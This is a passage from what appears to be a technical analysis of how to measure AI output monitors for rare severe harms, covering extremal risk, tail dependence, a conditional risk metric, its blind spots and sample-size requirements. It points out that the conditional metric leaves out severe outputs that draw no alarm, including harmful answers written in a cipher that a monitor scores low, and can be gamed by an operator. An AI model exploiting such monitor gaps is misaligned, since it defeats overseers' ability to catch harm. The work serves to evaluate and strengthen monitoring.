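1. If the alarm ratio is zero or infinite in the limit, R is 1 already. So suppose that the number of alarms per event stays between two positive bounds.
2. If f(X) + N exceeds u, at least one of the two parts exceeds u/2. Precision is therefore at most P(f(X) > u/2 | alarm) + P(N > u/2 | alarm).
3. The alarm depends only on X, which carries no information about N. So P(N > u/2 | alarm) is simply P(N > u/2), which tends to zero.
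4. P(f(X) > u/2 | alarm) is at most P(f(X) > u/2) ÷ P(alarm), which equals

[P(f(X) > u/2) ÷ P(N > u/2)] × [P(N > u/2) ÷ P(N > u)] × [P(N > u) ÷ P(alarm)]

The ratio of the two tails at u/2 tends to zero by assumption. Halving the level multiplies the tail of N by 2^α in the limit, where α is its tail index. Because N > u is enough to cause an event, P(N > u) / P(alarm) can't exceed the number of events per alarm, which is bounded. The product of these three factors therefore tends to zero.

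5. Precision thus tends to zero. Recall is precision times the number of alarms per event, so it also tends to zero, and R = 1.

This proof uses only one fact about the classifier, that X is its only input, so the result holds even when f is known exactly. Suppose f(X) has a Pareto tail with index 3 and N has one with index 2, the tails that Legrand and colleagues later use in a simulation. At level 100, about 1 output in 10,000 is an event. The rule "raise an alarm if f(X) exceeds 100" never gives a false alarm, but it catches only 1% of events, so its risk is 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 21.5 produces about as many alarms as events, but only 1% of those alarms are true, and the risk is 0.995. A larger f(X) always makes an event more likely, so no other classifier based on X could catch more events with the same number of alarms. To catch half the events, the operator would have to flag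 nearly half of all outputs.

In the previous section, moving the threshold fixed a monitor whose score was severity to the power 2/3, because that score contained all the information on the wrong scale. Here the information is missing, which moving the threshold cannot supply. Legrand and colleagues point out that the usual trick of converting variables to ranks, or rescaling them to a common distribution, fails for the same reason. Rescaling X changes how we write f but leaves f(X) and N unchanged, and ranking the final score only moves the threshold.

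The result is sensitive to which of f(X) and N has the heavier tail, and the difference may be too small to determine. If both have equally heavy Pareto tails, each causes half of the extreme events, so the rule f(X) > u catches half of them without false alarms and R is 0.5. If N has the lighter tail, the same rule has an R of 0. If the tail index is 2.1 for f(X) and 2 for N, the theorem applies and R is 1, but at level 100 the rule catches a little under 40% of events. Even at level 1 million, which roughly one output in a trillion exceeds, its risk is only about 0.8.

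Whether this describes AI monitors depends on what the monitor reads and how the team defines severity. A monitor that reads only the user's request can't see the random choices the model will make in its answer, and these may decide whether the answer is harmful. If the monitor reads the answer and reviewers grade severity from the same text, little is hidden from the monitor except the reviewers' inconsistency. If severity means damage in the world, it also depends on who the user is and what they do next, and that part could well have the heavier tail.

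### A limit measure that sits on the axes

To say more about classifiers with R = 1, we need a description of two tails at once. Multivariate regular variation extends the power law from one variable to several. Write Z for the pair (severity, score). As Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2018) define it in *Hidden regular variation, copula models, and the limit behavior of conditional excess*, Z is regularly varying if, for some scaling function b(t) that grows without limit,

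t × P(Z ÷ b(t) lies in A) → ν(A)

for suitable sets A that stay clear of the origin. Dividing by b(t) shrinks the picture until only about one observation in t is still visibly large, and the limit measure ν records where such observations fall. It obeys its own power law: if we stretch a set by a factor k, its measure falls by a factor k^α.

When events and alarms both mean exceeding the level u, the extremal risk is a ratio of two such measures:

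R = 1 − ν(both exceed 1) ÷ ν(at least one exceeds 1)

We can therefore tell the kind of dependence from where ν lies, as Das and Resnick (2016) do in *Hidden Regular Variation under Full and Strong Asymptotic Dependence*. If ν lies on the diagonal, severity and score are equal at the extremes and R is 0. If it fills a narrow wedge around the diagonal, the ratio of severity to score stays within fixed bounds. In the coin example, ν lies on two rays, with severity equal to half the score on one and one and a half times the score on the other. If ν lies entirely on the two axes, one variable is negligible when the other is large, so the region where both exceed 1 has measure zero and R is 1.

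Das and Fasen-Hartmann illustrate this with two independent variables that each exceed x with probability 1/x. With b(t) = t, a single variable gives

t × P(Z₁ > t·x) = 1/x

whatever the value of t, so both axes carry some of the measure. For the two together,

t × P(Z₁ > t·x and Z₂ > t·y) = 1 ÷ (t·x·y)

which tends to zero. The same thing happens to the Gaussian pair with correlation 0.8 once we convert its variables to this scale. An analyst who took ν at face value would put the chance of a joint extreme at zero, and Das, Mitra and Resnick (2011), in *Living on the Multi-Dimensional Edge*, warn that this may be naive. In the Gaussian example, score and severity both reach their 1-in-1,000 levels in about 1 output in 3,800.

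A measure on the axes doesn't always mean asymptotic independence. Das and Fasen-Hartmann give the counterexample of a heavy-tailed variable Z paired with its square. Z² is so much larger than Z that all of ν lies on one axis, although each variable determines the other. The same problem arose with the monitor whose score was severity to the power 2/3. We can safely infer asymptotic independence from a measure on the axes only if the two tails are comparable, which for a classifier means that the alarm ratio is neither zero nor infinite.

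Resnick introduced hidden regular variation in 2002 to recover what ν loses. The idea is to remove the axes and examine the remaining region, where both variables are large, with a second scaling function b₀(t) that grows more slowly than b(t). For the two independent variables, b₀(t) = √t works:

t × P(Z₁ > √t·x and Z₂ > √t·y) = 1 ÷ (x·y)

The limit is now positive and follows its own power law, with index 2 rather than the index 1 of the single variables. In a sample of a million outputs, the largest single values are around a million, but the largest level that both variables exceed together is only around a thousand. On a plot scaled to the single values, the joint extremes therefore lie very close to the origin.

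### The coefficient of tail dependence

How fast do joint extremes become rare? Ledford and Tawn proposed a one-number answer in 1996. First convert both variables to a common scale on which each exceeds a high level x with probability about 1/x. Then assume that

P(both exceed x) = ℓ(x) × x^(−1/η)

where ℓ is a slowly varying function, such as a constant or a logarithm, and η (eta), the coefficient of tail dependence, lies between 0 and 1. On this scale, the index of the hidden power law is 1/η.

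The pair is asymptotically dependent if η is 1 and ℓ doesn't tend to zero, and asymptotically independent otherwise. Exact independence gives η = 0.5. If η is between 0.5 and 1, large values occur together more often than they would by chance, though less and less often as the level rises. If η is below 0.5, they occur together less often than they would by chance.

With ℓ fixed at 1, the joint probabilities are as follows.

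| Level x | One variable exceeds x | Both exceed x, η = 1 | Both exceed x, η = 0.75 | Both exceed x, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 464 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For a monitor with one alarm per event, recall is the joint probability divided by the single one. At η = 1, recall stays at 100%, or at 50% if ℓ is 0.5. As the level rises to 1,000, recall falls from 46% to 22% to 10% at η = 0.75, and from 10% to 1% to 0.1% at η = 0.5. The risk at η = 0.75 rises from 0.70 to 0.88 to 0.95. Both lower values of η lead to R = 1, but at level 1,000 the monitor with η = 0.75 catches a hundred times as many events as the one with η = 0.5.

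So η can differ between monitors that are equally worthless as measured by R. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, η is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.9 in the earlier example. In the heavier-noise example, η is 2/3. If alarms and events each have probability p in that example, they coincide mostly when f(X) alone exceeds the event level, which is about p^(−1/2). This happens with probability p^(3/2), so 1/η is 3/2.

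Ledford and Tawn's formula sets both variables against the same level. Ramos and Ledford (2009), in *A new class of models for bivariate joint tails*, developed a model of the whole region where both are large. Legrand and colleagues use an extended version of it:

P(alarm at level u and event at level v) = L(u, v) × (u^(−α_g) × v^(−α_Y))^(1/(2η))

Here α_g and α_Y are the tail indices of the alarms and the events, and L is a slowly varying function of the two levels. If both indices are 1 and the levels are equal, this reduces to Ledford and Tawn's formula. Separate levels let an analyst describe near misses, such as an output that reached the highest severity but set off only a lower-level alarm. Legrand and colleagues need separate levels for their conditional risk, which counts errors only where the alarm and the event both reached a lower level.

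Wadsworth, Tawn and colleagues (2015) note in *Modelling across extremal dependence classes* that the model applies only where both variables are large, and that under asymptotic independence this may not be the region of most practical interest. The model therefore does not cover a severe output that receives an unremarkable score.

### Estimating η from finite data

The usual method turns a problem about two variables into a problem about one. Both variables exceed a level exactly when the smaller of them does, so η describes the tail of the minimum. In a sample of n outputs, rank the scores from lowest to highest and replace each by (n + 1) ÷ (n + 1 − rank). Do the same for severity, and for each output keep the smaller of its two values, T. Then take the k largest values of T and compute

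estimate of η = average of log(T ÷ the next largest value below the k)

This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for power-law tails. Its standard error is roughly η/√k. De Carvalho and Ramos warn that treating the ranked values as ordinary data understates the uncertainty.

Even so, the formula shows that distinguishing η = 0.9 from η = 1 by two standard errors takes about 324 outputs in the joint tail. In the Gaussian example, using only outputs beyond both 1-in-1,000 levels would mean grading the severity of about 1.2 million outputs. Relaxing the cut-off to 1 in 100 reduces this to about 86,000, but bias becomes a concern because the slowly varying function is still changing too much at that level. The joint probability falls as if η were 0.85 between the 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 levels, and as if η were 0.88 between the 1-in-10,000 and 1-in-100,000 levels, while the true value is 0.9.

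Israelsson, Black and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced-bias estimation of the residual dependence index with unnamed marginals*, call estimating η "notoriously problematic". They designed estimators that are less biased and less sensitive to the choice of cut-off, and these did better than the Hill estimator in their simulations. An analyst who uses them still has to assume that the pattern in the sample continues beyond it.

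Two models can fit the data about equally well but predict very different recall for rarer events. Suppose that in 10,000 outputs, 100 have severity above level 100, and a monitor with matched alarms catches 22 of them. One model has η = 1 and a constant recall of 22%. The other has η = 0.75, which also gives 22% at this level. Only about 10 events exceed level 1,000, and the models predict two hits and one hit respectively, a difference too small to tell them apart. At level 100,000 they predict recalls of 22% and 2%. Data from lower levels would help only if recall were also constant there, which asymptotic dependence doesn't require. Recall may decline for a long time before it levels off, and Wadsworth and colleagues point out that the Ramos and Ledford approach tends to classify any decline as asymptotic independence.

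Real data show the same difficulty. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) reports tests on pairs of company shares, with asymptotic dependence as the null hypothesis. The test never rejected this hypothesis for JP Morgan and Citibank, rejected it at every threshold for JP Morgan and IBM, and gave results that changed with the threshold for Citibank and IBM.

Wadsworth and colleagues reanalysed measurements of waves and storm surges at Newlyn, in England. One earlier team had assumed asymptotic dependence, and another had assumed a Gaussian tail, which implies asymptotic independence. Wadsworth and colleagues used their own model, which covers both cases with a parameter that is positive under dependence. They estimated it at 0.54 for wave height and surge (95% interval 0.26 to 0.90) and at −0.21 for wave height and wave period (95% interval −0.40 to −0.03). The data favour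 dependence for the first pair and independence for the second, though the second interval only just excludes zero.

Because η depends only on the order of severities, it could be estimated roughly from the verbal grades that Sharma and colleagues gave to conversations with Claude, though those grades can't be used to estimate a tail index. An analyst could set a monitor to flag 1 conversation in 46, then 1 in 206, then 1 in 1,300, to match the three cumulative grades, and compare recall at each. If η were 0.9 and ℓ constant, recall would fall by about 30% across that range. But recall could fall just as much and still level off at a positive value further into the tail. The comparison would therefore support reporting R(u) at each of the three levels and the trend between them, but not an estimate of the limit R.

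## Proofs: the conditional risk and the misses it leaves out

The extremal risk R can't tell asymptotically independent monitors apart, because it gives them all a score of 1. Legrand and colleagues wanted a measure that could. Their conditional risk adds a lower level v, below u, and counts errors at level u only among outputs where both severity and the alarm reached v:

R(u,v) = P(miss or false alarm at u | event and alarm at v) ÷ P(event or alarm at u | event and alarm at v)

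The monitor therefore needs two kinds of alarm, a top alarm for level u and a lower alarm for level v. A safety team might block outputs that set off the top alarm and only log those that set off the lower one. Because alarms are nested, every output with a top alarm also has a lower alarm. If we call outputs above u severe, those between v and u mild, and those below v harmless, there are nine possible cases:

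| | No alarm | Lower alarm only | Top alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | left out | miss | hit |
| Mild | left out | no error | false alarm |
| Harmless | left out | left out | left out |

Only the hits, misses and false alarms in the table affect the result. In counts,

R(u,v) = 1 − hits ÷ (S + T − hits)

where S is the number of severe outputs with at least a lower alarm and T is the number of top alarms on outputs that are at least mild. The ratio hits ÷ S is recall among severe outputs that drew some alarm, and hits ÷ T is precision among top alarms on outputs that were at least mild. With these two conditional versions of recall and precision, the identity from the plain risk still holds:

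1 ÷ (1 − R(u,v)) = 1 ÷ conditional precision + 1 ÷ conditional recall − 1

If v is so low that every output exceeds it and sets off the lower alarm, nothing is left out and R(u,v) equals R(u).

The example in which severity is f(X) + N shows why the conditional risk leaves some outputs out. The monitor can't see N, which has the heavier tail, so severe outputs caused by N alone dominate the plain risk. Removing them leaves the region where score and severity are both large, which hidden regular variation describes. Engelke and colleagues therefore present the conditional risk as a refinement for problems where no asymptotically dependent classifier exists.

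A team that labels only flagged outputs can compute R(u,v) but not the plain risk, because every output that counts towards R(u,v) has set off at least a lower alarm.

### The formula under the Ramos and Ledford model

To obtain a limit, Legrand and colleagues let u grow and keep v close to a fixed fraction ε of it. They write the limit of R(u,v) as R_ε (R-epsilon). Under their extension of the Ramos and Ledford model, dividing joint probabilities by the probability of a hit gives two limits:

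P(event at u and alarm at v) ÷ P(hit) → ℓ(ε,1) × ε^(−α_g/(2η))

P(event at v and alarm at u) ÷ P(hit) → ℓ(1,ε) × ε^(−α_Y/(2η))

Here ℓ(s,t) is the limit of L(us,ut) ÷ L(u,u), where L is the model's slowly varying function, and α_g and α_Y are again the tail indices of alarms and events. The first limit is the number of severe outputs with at least a lower alarm, per hit. The second is the number of top alarms on outputs that are at least mild, per hit. These are S and T divided by the number of hits, so

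R_ε = 1 − 1 ÷ [ℓ(ε,1) × ε^(−α_g/(2η)) + ℓ(1,ε) × ε^(−α_Y/(2η)) − 1]

Suppose ε is 0.5, both tail indices are 2, and both values of ℓ are 1. Then each of the two terms in the bracket is 2^(1/η).

| η | Each term | R_ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 2.52 | 0.752 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.857 |

Monitors with η of 0.75 and 0.5 both have an extremal risk of 1, but their conditional risks differ. With everything else fixed, a higher η always gives a lower conditional risk, so Legrand and colleagues suggest that forecasters aim for the highest η.

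However, the function ℓ may also vary, and it can affect the risk more than η does. A perfect monitor also has η = 1, but its conditional risk is 0, not 0.667. Its top alarms are exactly the severe outputs, so both terms in the bracket must equal 1, which makes both values of ℓ equal to 0.5. If ℓ is 1 instead, then for every hit there are two severe outputs with at least a lower alarm, so recall can't exceed 50%. At η = 1, changing ℓ from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the risk by 0.667, while lowering η from 1 to 0.5 in the table raises it by only 0.19.

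Legrand and colleagues concede that the lowest conditional risk can depend on more than η, because two forecasters may differ in ℓ and α_g. The consequences are clearest for uninformative monitors.

### Scores of uninformative monitors

If a monitor raises alarms at random, whether an output is severe has no bearing on whether the monitor flags it. Conditional precision is then simply the share of at-least-mild outputs that are severe, and conditional recall is the share of lower alarms that are also top alarms. The conditional risk is therefore

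1 − 1 ÷ (lower alarms per top alarm + at-least-mild outputs per severe output − 1)

where lower alarms include those that are also top alarms. This independence value needs no theory of tails and holds at any pair of levels. In the worked example, halving the level multiplies both alarms and events by 4, so the value is 1 − 1/7, or 0.857, the same as in the row for η = 0.5.

A useless monitor therefore no longer scores 1, and the score it does get depends on the choice of levels. In the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues graded, about 1 in 1,300 was severe and 1 in 206 was moderate or worse. A monitor that raised equally frequent alarms at random would have a conditional risk of 0.91 at those two levels. With mild or worse (1 in 46) as the lower level, its conditional risk would be 0.98. Someone who knew only that 1 is the worst score might mistake 0.91 for a modest success.

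The conditional risk also treats the two trivial classifiers differently, although the plain risk was designed to treat them alike. For the never-alarm classifier, the conditional risk is zero divided by zero. The always-alarm classifier has complete conditional recall and a conditional precision of ε^α_Y, so its conditional risk is 1 − ε^α_Y. In the worked example this is 0.75, marginally better than the 0.752 of a monitor with η = 0.75.

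A random monitor gets a lower conditional risk if its top alarms are nearly as common as its lower ones. Suppose its score is independent of severity and has a tail index of 0.5, so that doubling the level removes only 29% of alarms. The bracket is then 1.41 + 4 − 1 = 4.41, and the conditional risk is 0.773. An informative monitor with a tail index of 2 and η = 0.6 has a bracket of 3.17 + 3.17 − 1 = 5.35 and a conditional risk of 0.813, so it ranks below the random monitor.

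With exact power laws, the random monitor flags 1 output in 10 at level 100, and only 1 in 10,000 of its alarms falls on a severe output, the rate expected by chance. The informative monitor raises as many alarms as there are severe outputs, and catches about 20 times as many of those outputs as random alarms of the same frequency would. The plain risk correctly ranks the informative monitor as better, but only narrowly, with 0.9989 against 0.9999 for the random monitor.

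Misses can't affect the conditional risk when a monitor gives only a yes-or-no verdict, such as a language model answering "harmful" or "harmless", and the team uses that verdict as the alarm at both levels. Every lower alarm is then also a top alarm, so conditional recall is always 100% and the conditional risk reduces to one minus conditional precision. One such monitor might catch 90 of 100 severe outputs and another only 9, and they would score the same if severe outputs made up the same share of the at-least-mild outputs each one flagged.

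### Severe outputs that drew no alarm

For safety, the main weakness is in the top left cell of the first table. The calculation leaves out severe outputs that don't set off even the lower alarm, which are the worst kind of miss. The following illustration, which is not from Legrand and colleagues, shows how much that can matter. Two monitors process traffic that contains 100 severe outputs, and each raises 100 top alarms.

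| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 | 10 |
| Severe outputs with at least a lower alarm | 60 | 15 |
| Top alarms on at-least-mild outputs | 70 | 15 |
| Severe outputs with no alarm | 40 | 85 |
| Plain risk R(u) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Conditional risk R(u,v) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Monitor A's conditional risk is 1 − 30 ÷ (60 + 70 − 30) = 0.7, and monitor B's is 1 − 10 ÷ (15 + 15 − 10) = 0.5. Monitor A catches three times as many severe outputs with the same number of top alarms, and monitor B gives no signal on 85 of the 100 severe outputs. Monitor B still has the better conditional risk because the comparison covers only the few severe outputs on which it gives a signal.

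This weakness follows from a lemma that Legrand and colleagues prove about the conditional risk. Suppose two monitors have the same number of hits and the same number of top alarms on at-least-mild outputs. The lemma implies that the one with fewer lower alarms on severe outputs has the same or a lower risk. In an early version of their paper, they conclude that the risk is smallest when the set of lower alarms is as small as possible. If the operator of monitor A switched off the lower alarm for the 30 severe outputs that set off nothing else, those outputs would set off no alarm at all, yet monitor A's conditional risk would fall from 0.70 to 0.57.

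By another part of the lemma, R(u,v) never increases as v rises towards u, and it equals 0 when v = u. Only hits remain at that point, so any monitor with at least one hit looks perfect.

No choice of v avoids the problem in the limit. One minus the conditional risk can't exceed conditional recall, which is ordinary recall divided by the share of severe outputs with at least a lower alarm. Under asymptotic independence, ordinary recall tends to zero. If the share with at least a lower alarm stayed above a fixed positive value, conditional recall would also tend to zero and the conditional risk would tend to 1. For an asymptotically independent monitor, the conditional risk can therefore stay below a fixed value less than 1 only if the share of severe outputs that it leaves out tends to 100%.

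The Gaussian monitor from the previous section, whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with severity, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose outputs above v are always ten times as common as outputs above u, and alarms are as frequent as events at both levels. Numerical integration shows that 9% of severe outputs trigger no alarm when 1 output in 100 is severe, 45% when 1 in 10,000 is severe, and 69% when 1 in a million is severe.

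The effect is more extreme in the example with heavier noise. At level 100, the monitor that raises an alarm when f(X) exceeds the level had a recall of 1% and a plain risk of 0.99, but its conditional risk, with v at 50, is about 0.06. As the level rises, the conditional risk tends to 0, the score of a perfect monitor, even though recall also tends to 0. This happens because severe outputs with f(X) above 50 nearly always have f(X) above 100 as well, and the conditional risk leaves out the 99% of severe outputs that N caused almost alone.

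When every monitor in the comparison reads the same X, it is fair to defend the conditional risk by saying that nobody could have caught those outputs. But safety teams also choose what a monitor reads, and harm that can't be predicted from requests alone may be visible to a second monitor that also reads the answers. The conditional risk drops these cases for the first monitor and keeps those that the second one flags at the lower level, so the first monitor is judged on easier cases. If a monitor gives low scores to every harmful answer written in a cipher, the conditional risk also drops those answers, just as it drops truly unpredictable ones.

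The Ramos and Ledford model can't fill this gap, because it describes only joint extremes. In *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities*, Wadsworth and Tawn (2013) mention an alternative due to Heffernan and Tawn, which models how one variable behaves when the other is extreme. For a monitor, that would mean modelling the scores of all severe outputs, including the low scores.

### The forecaster's dilemma

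The conditional risk also drops false alarms on harmless outputs, the bottom right cell of the first table. Forecasters know well the danger of scoring only cases with extreme outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a quantity and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each ideal forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. When they kept only cases in roughly the top 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist scored better. They conclude that if evaluators look only at cases where a catastrophe happened, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy.

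The conditional risk creates the same incentive for top alarms. It did not penalize monitor B for putting 85 of its 100 top alarms on harmless outputs, or monitor A for putting 30 there. Monitor B could raise a thousand more such alarms without changing its score.

Lerch and colleagues find it much safer to select cases by the forecast than by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise recommends grouping cases by their predicted values and averaging the outcomes in each group. The conditional risk selects partly by the forecast, since it requires a lower alarm, but it keeps only one of the groups. A team that followed the advice fully would also sample outputs with no alarm and estimate how many are severe. That group contains the 85 severe outputs that monitor B missed completely.

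The conditional risk does not penalise alarms on harmless outputs when it requires an event at the lower level, or missed severe outputs when it requires an alarm at that level. An operator who tuned a monitor to minimise this risk could exploit both gaps.

### Making the conditional risk safer to use

Four changes would make the conditional risk less misleading. Legrand and colleagues recommend only one of them, computing the risk at several thresholds.

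An operator can first match the number of alarms to the number of events at both levels. This stops a monitor from lowering its risk just because its alarms become rarer slowly as the level rises. In the earlier comparison, the random monitor with a tail index of 0.5 would, like every other monitor, have to raise a quarter as many alarms at the top level as at the lower one. Its conditional risk would rise from 0.773 to 0.857, while the informative monitor would stay at 0.813 and rank first. Matching also rules out the always-alarm classifier and the use of a single verdict for both levels.

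But matching doesn't solve the problem of excluded misses. Monitors A and B already raise as many top alarms as there are severe outputs. Even if we also assumed that 400 outputs are at least mild and that each monitor raises 400 lower alarms, every number in their table could stay the same.

The second change is to report the independence value beside the conditional risk. With matched alarms, the independence value is 1 − 1 ÷ (2r − 1), where r is the number of at-least-mild outputs per severe output. For r = 4 it is 0.857, so a conditional risk of 0.85 would be barely better than chance. A conditional risk above the independence value doesn't prove a monitor is useless.

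The heavier-noise example is again the counterexample. To match alarms to events, the operator raises a top alarm when f(X) exceeds 21.5 and a lower alarm when it exceeds 13.6. A result restated by Bobbia and Stoev confirms that this is the best possible monitor based on X at that alarm rate. It catches about a hundred times as many severe outputs as random alarms, yet its conditional risk is higher, at about 0.88 compared with about 0.86.

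This happens because the two parts of severity thin out at different rates. When the level doubles, the probability that f(X) exceeds it falls by a factor of 8, while the probability that severity exceeds it falls by a factor of only 4. The monitor's correct alarms come mostly from large values of f(X), so only about 1 in 8 of its top alarms on at-least-mild outputs falls on a severe one, compared with 1 in 4 for random alarms. The monitor's conditional recall is close to 100%, against 25% for random alarms, but this doesn't make up for the smaller share of its alarms that fall on severe outputs. In the limit, the brackets in the formula are 8 + 1 − 1 = 8 for the best possible monitor and 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 for the random one.

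The third change matters most for safety, and it is to report the share of severe outputs that drew no alarm. Its complement, the share that drew at least a lower alarm, links conditional recall to ordinary recall:

recall = share of severe outputs with some alarm × conditional recall

For monitor A this is 60% × 50% = 30%, and for monitor B it is 15% × 67% = 10%. The same calculation gives precision if the first factor is instead the share of top alarms that fall on at-least-mild outputs (70% for A and 15% for B). Both shares and both conditional rates are therefore enough to recover the plain risk.

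This loses the practical advantage of the conditional risk, since the team has to look for severe outputs among those with no alarm. The team can't avoid this search, because labels for flagged outputs alone don't show whether a monitor missed no severe outputs or 85 of them.

Finally, an analyst can vary v and report the whole series. The table below illustrates this for the Gaussian monitor when 1 output in 10,000 is severe and alarms are as frequent as events at both levels. The monitor and its top alarms are the same in every row.

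| Share of outputs above v | Severe outputs with no alarm | Conditional risk | Independence value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (plain risk) | 0% | 0.90 | 0.99995 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.88 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 0.79 | 0.947 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 58% | 0.71 | 0.889 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 73% | 0.48 | 0.667 |

The conditional risk falls by nearly half although the monitor hasn't changed, so a single value means little without its v. The gap between the monitor and random alarms also widens from 0.10 to 0.19, which may make it easier to tell a mediocre monitor from a useless one. But by the last row, the comparison leaves out nearly three quarters of the severe outputs.

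A lower level of 1 in 100 looks like a sensible compromise, since it leaves out only 9% of severe outputs. To keep that share small as severe outputs become rarer, the lower level has to rise more slowly than a fixed ratio between the two levels allows. Wadsworth and Tawn developed a theory in which the two levels may rise at different rates. For the Gaussian monitor, if severe outputs have probability p and the lower alarm has probability p^β, the share of severe outputs with no alarm tends to zero whenever β is below 0.64, the square of the correlation. With severe outputs at 1 in a million, a lower level of 1 in 1,000 leaves out 8% of them, while one of 1 in 100,000 leaves out 69%. But with β below 0.64, the conditional risk drifts back towards 1 by the earlier argument, as the plain risk does.

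Legrand and colleagues advise favouring a classifier that consistently beats its rivals over a wide range of high thresholds. They advise caution if the ranking changes strongly, which they say may mean all the classifiers are equally good or equally bad. Monitors A and B would trigger this warning, because their ranking reverses as v falls and their conditional risks rise from 0.70 and 0.50 to the plain values of 0.82 and 0.95. But the two monitors are not equally good, since monitor A raises no alarm for 40% of severe outputs and monitor B for 85%. The ranking changes because the conditional risk leaves out more of monitor B's misses when v is higher.

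## Proofs: how many labelled cases an estimate needs

A team estimates R(u) from a labelled sample by dividing the number of errors by the number of outputs with an event or an alarm. It estimates the conditional risk the same way, from a smaller set of outputs.

Call the outputs in the denominator relevant cases, and let N be the number of them we expect in the sample. Legrand and colleagues prove that in a large sample of independent outputs the estimate is approximately normally distributed around R, with

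variance = R(1 − R) ÷ N

This is the usual variance of a proportion. Each relevant case is either an error, with probability R, or a hit, and cases the classifier correctly leaves unflagged add no information. N is unknown, but the number of relevant cases in the sample can be used in its place.

Suppose R is 0.8 and the team wants a standard error of 0.05. The team then needs 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 64 relevant cases. If these occur twice in 100,000 outputs, the team has to label 3.2 million randomly drawn outputs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, or 12.8 million.

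A standard error of 0.05 is also too coarse for a monitor that raises many false alarms. The working classifier from the first section has a risk of 0.991, and a monitor with no hits has a risk of 1. Telling them apart requires a standard error that is small compared with the difference, 1 − R. The standard error divided by 1 − R equals √(R ÷ hits).

| Risk R | Relevant cases for a standard error of 0.05 | Relevant cases for a standard error of 10% of 1 − R | Hits among the latter |
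|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1,900 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 9,900 | 99 |

For a poor monitor, the second column gives a misleadingly small number of cases, and the normal approximation breaks down. If all 64 relevant cases in a sample are errors, the estimated risk is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet at 95% confidence the data rule out only risks below about 0.95. The last column is a better guide. By that measure, a team needs up to 100 hits, however many false alarms come with them. The working classifier has 90 hits in 10 million outputs, so getting 100 hits would take about 11 million outputs.

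These numbers are based on the assumption that outputs are independent. If one user sends 20 versions of the same attack and the monitor treats them all alike, they count as closer to one case than to 20.

### The gap between a finite level and the limit

The theorem concerns the limiting risk R, but the data come from a finite level u. Legrand and colleagues therefore add a bias condition, which requires the gap between R and the risk at u to be negligible compared with the standard error. Raising u usually narrows this gap but leaves fewer relevant cases, which increases the standard error.

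For example, the Gaussian monitor with a correlation of 0.8 has a risk of 0.85 when 1 output in 1,000 is an event, but its limiting risk is 1. With 64 relevant cases at that level, the standard error is about 0.045, so the gap of 0.15 is more than three standard errors wide. Labelling more outputs at the same level shrinks the standard error without changing the gap, so the gap becomes even more standard errors wide.

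A team can avoid the problem by reporting R(u) at a stated level and using R(u) in the variance formula, in which case the bias condition no longer matters.

The conditional risk has the same variance formula as the plain risk but fewer relevant cases. Monitor B in the previous section had 190 relevant cases for the plain risk and 20 for the conditional risk. Its conditional risk of 0.50 looks better than its plain risk of 0.95, but the smaller sample gives it a standard error of 0.11 instead of 0.02.

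### Comparing two monitors on the same outputs

The two monitors described earlier catch 60 and 50 of 100 harmful outputs with 100 alarms each. Their risks, 80/140 and 100/150, differ by 0.095. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.057, so the difference would be only 1.7 standard errors.

But the estimates aren't independent. Both monitors face the same harmful outputs, some of which are hard for any monitor, and they may raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. Legrand and colleagues prove that the two estimates are jointly normal and give their covariance. At a fixed level it is approximately

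covariance = (A − R₁ × B − R₂ × C + R₁ × R₂ × D) ÷ (N₁ × N₂)

where A counts outputs that both monitors get wrong, B counts relevant cases for the first monitor that the second gets wrong, C is the reverse, and D counts outputs that are relevant for both. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives an ordinary Z-test.

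Suppose both monitors catch 45 of the harmful outputs, both miss 35, and they share 30 false alarms. Then A = 65, B = 80, C = 70 and D = 130, and the covariance is about 0.00105. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.057 to 0.033, so the same difference is now 2.8 standard errors.

Treating the estimates as independent can also understate the standard error. If the monitors caught only 20 harmful outputs in common and shared no false alarms, the covariance would be negative and the standard error would rise to 0.063.

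The preprint by Legrand and colleagues appears to scale the covariance term incorrectly. It multiplies the term by the square root of the ratio of the smaller to the larger number of relevant cases, whereas a direct calculation gives the ratio itself. The error makes little difference with 140 and 150 cases, but it makes the covariance ten times too large when one monitor has a hundred times as many relevant cases as the other.

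The test also assumes that the team fixed both thresholds in advance. If the team adjusts them until each monitor raises exactly 100 alarms on the test data, each extra hit means one fewer false alarm, so the false alarms are no longer separate evidence. The team can then make a simpler comparison by counting the harmful outputs that only one monitor caught. In the first example, the first monitor alone caught 15 and the second alone caught 5. The difference of 10 has a standard error of roughly √20, or 4.5, so it is about 2.2 standard errors from zero. That is still decent evidence for the first monitor, but weaker than the 2.8 from the Z-test.

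### Learning a classifier from extreme inputs

These formulas apply to a classifier that is already built. A developer who picks the best of many candidates on the same data needs a stronger guarantee, because the chosen classifier's measured risk may be low by luck. Legrand and colleagues prove one such guarantee for linear classifiers. Under joint regular variation and some further conditions, the classifier with the lowest measured risk converges to the one with the lowest extremal risk, though they don't say how fast.

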